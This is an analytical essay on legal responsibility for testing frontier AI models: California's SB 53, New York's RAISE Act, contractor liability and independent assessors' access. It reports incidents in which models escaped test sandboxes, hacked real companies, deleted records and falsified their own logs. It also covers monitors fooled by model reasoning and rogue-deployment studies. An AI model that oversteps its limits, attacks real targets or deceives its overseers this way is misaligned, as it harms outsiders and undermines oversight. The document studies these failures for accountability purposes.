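SB 53 has more force than a law that only requires disclosure, because developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for biological risks, skipping such a test is a violation, and the state can enforce the promise even though it was voluntary. The developer can still take the promise back, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. These rules give developers an incentive to promise little in the first place, although a vague framework may embarrass a company whose competitors have published detailed ones.

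SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them.

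In the photograph case, if the company promised in its framework to have outside biology tests done for every model, it broke the law by skipping them, but if it promised them only "where appropriate", it probably didn't. Careless testing is not a violation in itself, because although the legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", it didn't make due care one of the law's requirements.

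The company may face greater legal risk from its public statements. If it announced that it had "thoroughly tested the model for biological risks", it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable, because its evaluation lead knew that the test used only text and had received three warnings about photographs. The statement "Our written test found no serious danger" would have been true, though perhaps still misleading about a model that reads images.

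The company would not have to tell the state about the academic's discovery, at least not as a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth concerns models that deceive their developers. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It killed and injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's models had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, though a lawyer could argue that the exemption didn't apply because ExploitGym tested hacking. The European Code is clearer, giving a signatory five days to send a first report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

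### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The legislature had passed a stricter version in 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the amended text, drops that rule and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

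California and New York word their requirements differently, which could matter for evaluators. In California, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the use of third parties, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" their use. A developer that says only that it uses third parties "where appropriate" has given very little detail, and New York might reasonably ask which risks call for outside testing and who decides. Still, a detailed explanation of why a company doesn't use outsiders could satisfy New York's law.

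New York has stronger supervision than California. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can make rules and require further disclosures. Large developers must register with DIGIT and pay its costs, and they face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file the required statement. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

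The state is also setting up its own evaluator. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Outside testing could therefore become common in New York even though developers don't have to arrange it. But the RAISE Act doesn't give the state the Commission's power to demand access to a model, so the centre may have to rely on developers' cooperation or on publicly available versions of models.

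The hypothetical developer would owe no penalty under the RAISE Act for releasing its model in December 2026. If it released the model in January 2027, the result would be much the same as in California, except that a vague framework would be riskier. A misleading announcement would be a violation, and so would skipping outside tests that the framework promised. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be about 0.01 per cent of the company's turnover, compared with 3 per cent in Europe.

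If somebody later used the model to make the virus, the victims couldn't sue under the RAISE Act, because only the state can enforce it. They might sue under other laws, which the Act leaves in place. The Act also states that it doesn't prevent a large developer from arguing that somebody else, such as the contractor who wrote the biology test, was responsible for the harm. That argument wouldn't by itself make the contractor liable, since the victims would still need a legal basis for a claim against it.

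### Whether the duty is the company's alone

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer, especially a large one | Frontier developer, especially a large one |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes for signatories, with two exemptions | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it |
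| Duties on outside evaluators | Only on experts whom the Commission appoints | None | None |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three systems, the developer owes the duty and pays the penalty, but its employees don't have to do the work. A signatory to the European Code usually needs independent evaluators as well as employees to discharge its duty. California and New York leave the choice to the developer, which could have outsiders run every test. So it is wrong, as a description of the law, to say that only employees can discharge a developer's duty to evaluate. The law gives much more support to the narrower claim that the company itself must judge the results and decide on release. Under the Code, outsiders'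 findings can inform that decision, but the signatory must determine whether the risk is acceptable.

The law mostly supports the other claim, that outsiders don't inherit the duty. The experts the Commission appoints are only a partial exception, because they owe their duties to the Commission and don't take over the developer's. Other outsiders can raise concerns but mostly don't have to. For instance, contractors can anonymously report a developer to the AI Office, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers.

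The Code shifts a little responsibility for staffing to external evaluators. A signatory must make sure that evaluation teams have enough staff, but it may rely on an external evaluator's assurance that they do. If a firm wrongly assures the developer that four people are enough, and they run out of time before finishing the evaluation, the developer has a good defence on staffing. The Commission has no power under the Code to fine the firm, however. Any claim against the firm would probably have to come from the developer, under their contract.

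## Contracted evaluators and what stays with the developer

The laws on frontier AI put almost no duties on the firms that developers pay to test their models, so those firms' duties depend mainly on their contracts. A contract can divide the work of a test in detail, but it binds only the companies that sign it, and a test that goes wrong can hurt other people. In 2026, models from four developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests built by one contracted evaluator, Irregular.

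### What a developer buys

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that simulates cyberattacks to test how well AI models can carry them out. It started in 2023 and raised $80 million in 2025, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. A typical job involves thousands of simulations with the new model and at least one other for comparison. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the usual turnaround at about 48 to 72 hours.

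Developers who wrote all their own tests would probably think of fewer scenarios. Anthropic says outside partners offer more variety than it could build alone and provide independent assessments. Meta's spokesman also called Irregular "an independent testing company". Irregular is independent in that Meta doesn't own it, but its customers are the developers whose models it tests, so it has more reason to please them than an unpaid assessor does.

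A contract for this kind of work has to cover more than a price and a deadline. After the incidents, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees such matters as scope, internet access, monitoring and incident notice with outside testers. Together with indemnity, which lawyers would add to almost any such contract, these are the main terms:

| Term | What the parties need to settle |
|---|---|
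| Scope | Which systems the model may attack and which it must leave alone |
| Environment | Who builds the sandbox, whether it connects to the internet, and who checks |
| Monitoring | Who watches the runs, whether they watch live, and who can stop a run |
| Incident notice | Whom each party must tell if something goes wrong, and how soon |
| Indemnity | Who bears the cost if an outsider claims compensation |

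The developer and the evaluator may interpret ordinary words in these terms differently. For example, a contract might require an "isolated environment", which the developer takes to mean that the model can't reach the internet. The evaluator might think it means only that the model can't reach the evaluator's own office network.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose an evaluator promises the developer up to €1 million for claims that result from the evaluator's mistakes. The model escapes from a sandbox the evaluator built badly and wrecks a hospital supplier's database, and the supplier wins €5 million from the developer. The developer can recover €1 million from the evaluator but must pay the other €4 million itself. If the evaluator has gone bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the full €5 million. The supplier never agreed to the €1 million limit, so the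 limit doesn't reduce its claim against either company.

### When a hirer is liable for its contractor

However, the supplier might have trouble winning anything from the developer. In English and American law, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, but someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. If the electrician carelessly starts a fire while wiring the extension and it spreads next door, the neighbour can normally sue the electrician but not the builder, who promised safe wiring only to the homeowner.

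This rule protects hirers only from liability for someone else's negligence. A developer that chose an obviously incompetent evaluator, or gave a good one the wrong information, could be liable for its own negligence.

Courts also make an exception for some dangerous work. In the English case *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. The photographers lit magnesium powder to make a flash and burned the curtains. The Court of Appeal held that the company was liable to the cinema's owners because the work was inherently dangerous, but that it could recover the money from the photographers. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the same court limited this exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

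The American version is broader. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a hirer can be liable when a contractor carelessly fails to take special precautions, if the hirer should have recognised that the work would create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm without them. This applies even if the contract required the precautions.

The other main exception is the non-delegable duty. Annie Woodland was ten when she got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson in Essex, run by an outside contractor, and suffered serious brain damage. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council responsible for the school would be liable for any negligence by the swimming teacher or lifeguard, even if it had arranged the lesson carefully. Lord Sumption explained that such a duty arises when vulnerable or dependent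 people are already in an organisation's care, the organisation has a positive duty to protect them, and they can't control how it does so. If it delegates an essential part of that protection to a contractor who carries it out negligently, the organisation remains liable.

The name "non-delegable" is a little misleading. Unlike the wedding singer, who can't send anyone else to sing, the council could let a contractor teach swimming, but it couldn't pass on the liability.

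Frontier evaluation fits *Woodland* badly. The hospital supplier depended on the two companies as much as Annie did on the council, and had no more control over what they did. But it had no earlier relationship with the developer and was never in its care. Someone who fell ill because a contractor's poor test had missed a biological danger would face the same problem. A court would have to stretch the rule a long way to protect the whole public as it protects schoolchildren, though one could argue that a developer takes on a positive duty to the public when it promises to test its models.

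The exception for dangerous work looks more promising, at least in America. A hacking test can be very dangerous if its sandbox leaks, but it is fairly safe if the sandbox is properly sealed. This counts against applying the exception in England, because precautions remove most of the danger, but in favour of applying it in America, where the exception is meant for work that needs special precautions. The supplier would still have to show physical harm, and it isn't clear that losing a database would count.

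No court appears to have ruled on these questions for a frontier evaluation. The supplier might do better to argue that the developer itself was negligent, for example by providing a model without its usual safeguards and never asking whether the sandbox was sealed. The supplier could also sue the evaluator, which is liable for its own negligence, though a young company may not be able to pay damages.

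### The open internet connection

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records for similar incidents two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular had built the test environments for all six runs.

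Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of the search, and by the next day had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations, and on 30 July it published its findings. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In each test, the model had to break into the computers of a fictional company and retrieve a piece of hidden information. The model had internet access, although Anthropic had told it in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had none. When it couldn't reach the fictional target, it found real ones. The worst damage came from four runs with the model Opus 4.7, which got into a company's database, downloaded users' data and deleted records.

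The companies explain the connection in slightly different ways. Anthropic calls it a "misunderstanding" with its partner in one place and a "misconfiguration" in another. Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". These words imply different things about who was at fault. If both companies had agreed on a sealed environment and Irregular left it open, then Irregular failed to provide what it had promised. If they had never properly settled whether the environment would be sealed, both were at fault for starting the test.

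Some evidence suggests that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on how to run the tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source familiar with the matter, who said that the parties were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically did use the internet. The source is anonymous, but Irregular now plans to document every test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which also suggests that the agreement was unclear. Most likely, a vague agreement allowed a wrong setting to go unnoticed.

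Irregular's staff also mistakenly gave the fictional target in one scenario the same name as a little-known real website, which their usual check had missed. Irregular points out that the model's instructions included the correct addresses inside the simulation, that the vast majority of runs stayed there, and that nobody had told the model to attack the real site. But Anthropic's prompt neither prohibited attacking the real site nor limited where the model could look.

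| Task | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the target | Irregular | One name matched a real website |
| Set up the network | Irregular | The machines could reach the internet |
| Give the model its rules | Anthropic | The prompt denied internet access and set no limits on targets |
| Check the connection before the test | Apparently neither | Each company was unaware that it was open |
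| Watch the runs | Both, to some extent | Neither noticed the break-ins until July |
| Tell the organisations affected | Anthropic, for its own models | It contacted them three days after identifying the incidents |
| Decide what the results mean for release | Anthropic | The decision never left the company |

Irregular had taken over building the test and had its own duty to do so carefully. Both companies had some responsibility for watching the runs, but neither seems to have assigned anyone to confirm that the environment matched the prompt. The same thing happened at the invented developer that released a retrained model because two of its teams relied on each other. Those teams had the same managers, who could rewrite the checklist. No one manages both Anthropic and Irregular, so their contract has to assign these checks. If the contract is unclear, the developer is in the best position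 to fix it because it can withhold the model until somebody has checked.

Irregular has a reasonable excuse for not noticing the break-ins as they happened. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and ordinary security software is little help because it flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. Irregular has much less excuse for the connection, which somebody could have tested before the first run. A turnaround of two or three days leaves little time for such checks, but a developer that wants results that quickly is partly responsible for what the evaluator leaves out.

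Earlier in 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some risky tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The same report names precautions that both companies could have taken, so Anthropic was choosing how to act next, not admitting that it alone was at fault. The choice is sensible, because if each company waits for the other to fix a shared problem, it may never get fixed. But it doesn't settle who should compensate the company whose records the model deleted.

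Meta responded differently when it disclosed its own incident in August. Its spokesman attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". That may accurately describe what went wrong with the network, but Meta's model did the hacking, and Meta had decided where to test it.

### One evaluator and four developers

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during the same kind of test. OpenAI published this on 4 August, and Meta followed a day later. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed it only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

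Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that these events show more about how developers manage a supplier than about what their models can do. Irregular similarly describes all the disclosures as the same underlying issue, arising from a single test scenario. That seems too simple, because Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The matching name can't explain all three, but they all involved the open connection.

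Sharing an evaluator carries a risk but also has an advantage. One company's mistake affected four developers, none of which seems to have noticed anything for weeks or months. But once one of them did notice, Irregular could warn the others within days. With separate evaluators, each developer would have had to discover the problem itself or wait for somebody to publish it.

Responsibility for telling the public is less clear. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. Google did inform the affected companies, and it also notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular delayed its account until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. Suppliers normally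 do this for their customers, but it meant that the company that knew about all the incidents wrote about them last. The delay probably did little harm to security, because Anthropic had described the basic problem in July, but it kept people from knowing that Google's testing had the same weakness.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the problem was more with the testing than with the models. The models' written reasoning often described the real systems as part of the simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value.

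The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 and another of Irregular's environments. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

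On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation. It now thought the models had been reckless and their reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them carry on with the task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Its best evidence came from rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered information. Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, mostly kept going even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, but it became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The July report had given a third, unreleased model some credit for stopping once it identified its target as real,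 but the model carried on in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

This affects how much of the responsibility Anthropic can share with Irregular, which built the environments but had no part in training the models. If a model will attack strangers despite good evidence that they are real, its developer has a problem that no evaluator caused. Predicting this behavior wasn't Irregular's job either, and Anthropic's own tests before release hadn't revealed it.

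Irregular's part still mattered. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But Anthropic was responsible for the prompt, and the result with Opus 4.7 suggests that a few sentences about which targets were off limits might have prevented the worst damage.

### What partners must now do

Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, then resumed them with a new set of practices. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices. They apply in full to partners that run hacking tests with their own tools or sandboxes, and Anthropic says it follows them too.

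The sandbox must have no internet access by default, and someone has to verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, the partner and Anthropic have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Before the real runs, partners should have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because models given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to complete them.

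Prompts must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". A description can be false, as it was with Irregular, and then the model has no instruction to follow. Partners should also monitor every run live and end it if the model exceeds these limits.

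Monitoring may be the hardest of these to do well. Anthropic tested an existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught all the main incidents, but a partner that builds its own could easily repeat the older one's mistake. The practices require partners to monitor the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning, which should help.

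Partners now have a clear duty to make the check that nobody made before. Anthropic is still responsible for seeing that they do, and it has promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers. The published practices don't explain how it will carry out those checks, and they set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident. Partners will also need more time. If a developer imposes the new duties without changing the schedule, an evaluator may not be able to search its sandbox for leaks, confirm that every task has a solution, and still deliver in 48 hours.

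Better contracts might not protect Anthropic in court either, because, under the American rule on peculiar risks, a hirer can be liable even if it told the contractor to take precautions.

Doing all the testing in-house would avoid misunderstandings with suppliers, but it would not prevent every incident. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI ran itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other incidents, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some involved American government websites. Anthropic considers the incidents in its report much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect.

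### Access through a contractor

A contractor's access to a model can also create a danger, even if the contractor runs its tests well. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, reportedly by using a contractor's permissions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since, though a source said they had not used it for hacking.

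Anyone who receives access to a restricted model has a duty to guard it, and a contract can spell out how. The developer still decides who gets access and how much, and it can cut off an account with unusual activity. These powers are a good reason to think Anthropic kept most of the responsibility for protecting the public from misuse of Mythos, even if a contractor had been careless. With Irregular, Anthropic could at least say it had believed the environment was sealed. But it gave outsiders access to Mythos on purpose, so it had to expect that some would guard it badly.

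### The AI Security Institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same week that Anthropic was investigating Irregular's tests. The *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to trick a volunteer who maintains a piece of public software into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

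In this test, AISI had deliberately turned on the internet connection so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't given the models rules for using the internet, and errors in some prompts led models to conclude that they had no legitimate way to solve the task.

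AISI's security staff noticed strange network traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They caught it through general monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring for this kind of test. AISI still discovered the problem itself within days, whereas the break-ins in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for much longer, in one case from January until August. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the activity. That is a long time for a developer not to know that its model has been acting against real people, and it suggests that government institutes need agreed deadlines for reporting incidents as much as paid evaluators do.

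The division of responsibility is simpler here. AISI designed the test, wrote the prompts and chose to connect the models to the internet, so it was responsible for most of the operational failures. The developers had trained the models and allowed AISI to run them without filters. If the volunteer had accepted the code and someone had suffered a loss, the rule about independent contractors would not have helped the developers, because they hadn't hired AISI. A court would have had to decide whether AISI had been negligent in running the test, and whether the developers had been negligent in giving it models that could do this and not asking how it would contain them.

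## Independent assessors: access, payment and control of the report

Unlike Irregular, an independent assessor has no paying customers to please, but it can examine little unless the developer gives it access. METR has worked with several developers on these terms. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But developers do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which helps with both its evaluations and its other research.

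An assessor of AI models should carefully examine what the developer gives it access to and report honestly what it couldn't examine. People who rely on the report can fairly blame the assessor for missing a problem in what it could examine, but not for missing one elsewhere, unless it reported that the whole model was safe. If the developer can remove material from the report, the assessor should disclose that too.

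Few people can hold an assessor to this. A developer can decline to invite it back, but members of the public, who may have the most to lose from a bad assessment, can do little except stop believing the assessor.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own argument

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the passages Anthropic planned to remove before publication. Anthropic therefore set the main question, though METR could add its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessors read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic's staff answered questions in writing and on calls.

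METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. A model penalised for this might learn to hide bad plans instead of dropping them, which would falsely reassure anyone reading its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

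METR also wanted to know whether employees would give the same answers as their employer. Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. It can therefore be held responsible for how well it judged Anthropic's argument, but not for the truth of every fact in it.

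A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing it. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. METR disagreed with Anthropic on several points but accepted its main conclusion, so it is unknown how Anthropic would have handled a review that rejected that conclusion.

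METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 the following March, again with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak. It also worried that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

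Neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, during one of Irregular's tests. This happened before the model's release, so METR's remark about public use was still correct, but the reviewers would surely have wanted to know. METR isn't to blame for missing it, since Anthropic did too. In August, Anthropic found the break-in because it was collecting transcripts for a later METR investigation. This suggests that assessors should ask for raw records as well as a developer's written case.

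### Four companies and a right to leave quietly

A METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic as a red-teamer. Someone in this position can look for weaknesses that the company hasn't thought to write about. An Anthropic staff member initiated the placement, and no law required the company to offer another. An arrangement like this may end when the employee who started it changes jobs.

METR published some of the findings from this placement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May 2026. The report mainly covered a larger study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR designed this assessment itself, whereas before it had reviewed a developer's argument. The companies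 gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the study silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved non-public information for the report.

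A right of silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. If six developers join a study and the two with the most alarming results leave, the report covers only the other four, and readers never learn about the two that should worry them most. There is no sign that this happened in METR's study, but there would be none if a developer had left silently.

The right also gives a company more leverage in arguments about redactions, because an assessor that pushes too hard may lose the company's cooperation. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected such decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a greater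 loss to readers, since a government with few inspectors would want to know which company to visit first.

METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can fairly hold it responsible for what it wrote about the risk across the four companies. But a study done on these terms is poorly suited to showing whether a particular company failed in its duty to evaluate.

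### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to study how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total, although OpenAI had planned for only two days. OpenAI invited them back once to clarify how it had compiled the data and again to provide a fuller set of transcripts, after METR had pointed out gaps.

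METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the limits on the investigators' work. They had seven questions to answer. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

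The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One analysis agent described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive, though METR found no evidence that this was intentional. Agents in the incident had also worked out how to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

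The most serious gap was that the investigators couldn't run the unreleased prototype behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't rerun the prototype with altered information, which Anthropic did with its own models.

OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it model use worth roughly $400,000. This is less worrying than a fee of the same size, since METR used it up on the investigation. But it shows how expensive such an inquiry can be, and an assessor that needs this much help from the company it is investigating can't easily begin without that company's consent.

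METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled the paraphrases. It also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

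The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already said what a thorough investigation would need: outside investigators able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for causes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI provided many transcripts, and its staff answered questions, but it did not offer access to the main model or nearly that much time.

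METR is therefore responsible for its account of what the agents did in the week from 7 July, but not for judging whether OpenAI's staff handled the earlier warnings properly, which was never part of its job. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check the claims in it. Someone who reads only that OpenAI brought in independent investigators could easily assume that METR examined the company's conduct as well as the models'.

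### Wider access at Anthropic

In September, METR was offered better terms for investigating the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but an extension needed both sides' agreement, so Anthropic could formally refuse one.

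Anthropic then let METR staff work inside the company on a continuing basis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. One of these people said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions with evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

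Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

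Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest tier, and evaluators in the other two have less freedom. Those in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier see less, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after this review.

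Anthropic says it starts new firms on stricter terms because they need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. That is sensible when the firms will be handling dangerous information. But Anthropic also decides which firms move to less strict terms, which gives a new firm a reason to make its first review mild.

METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November that was separate from its investigation of the break-ins, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. The study drew on 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the change.

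This finding bears on Anthropic's earlier decision that its models had not crossed the threshold for dramatically faster research, a decision based partly on the lack of a sustained doubling. After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Accountability requires outsiders to question a company's judgement in public, and here they used the company's own data to do so.

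Readers can only partly check who is right. METR wrote that the public version left out some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious. But McCandlish is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve the company's risk assessments. It would be better if someone without a stake in those assessments settled disputes about what the public may read.

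| | Sabotage report review, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation | Resident team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
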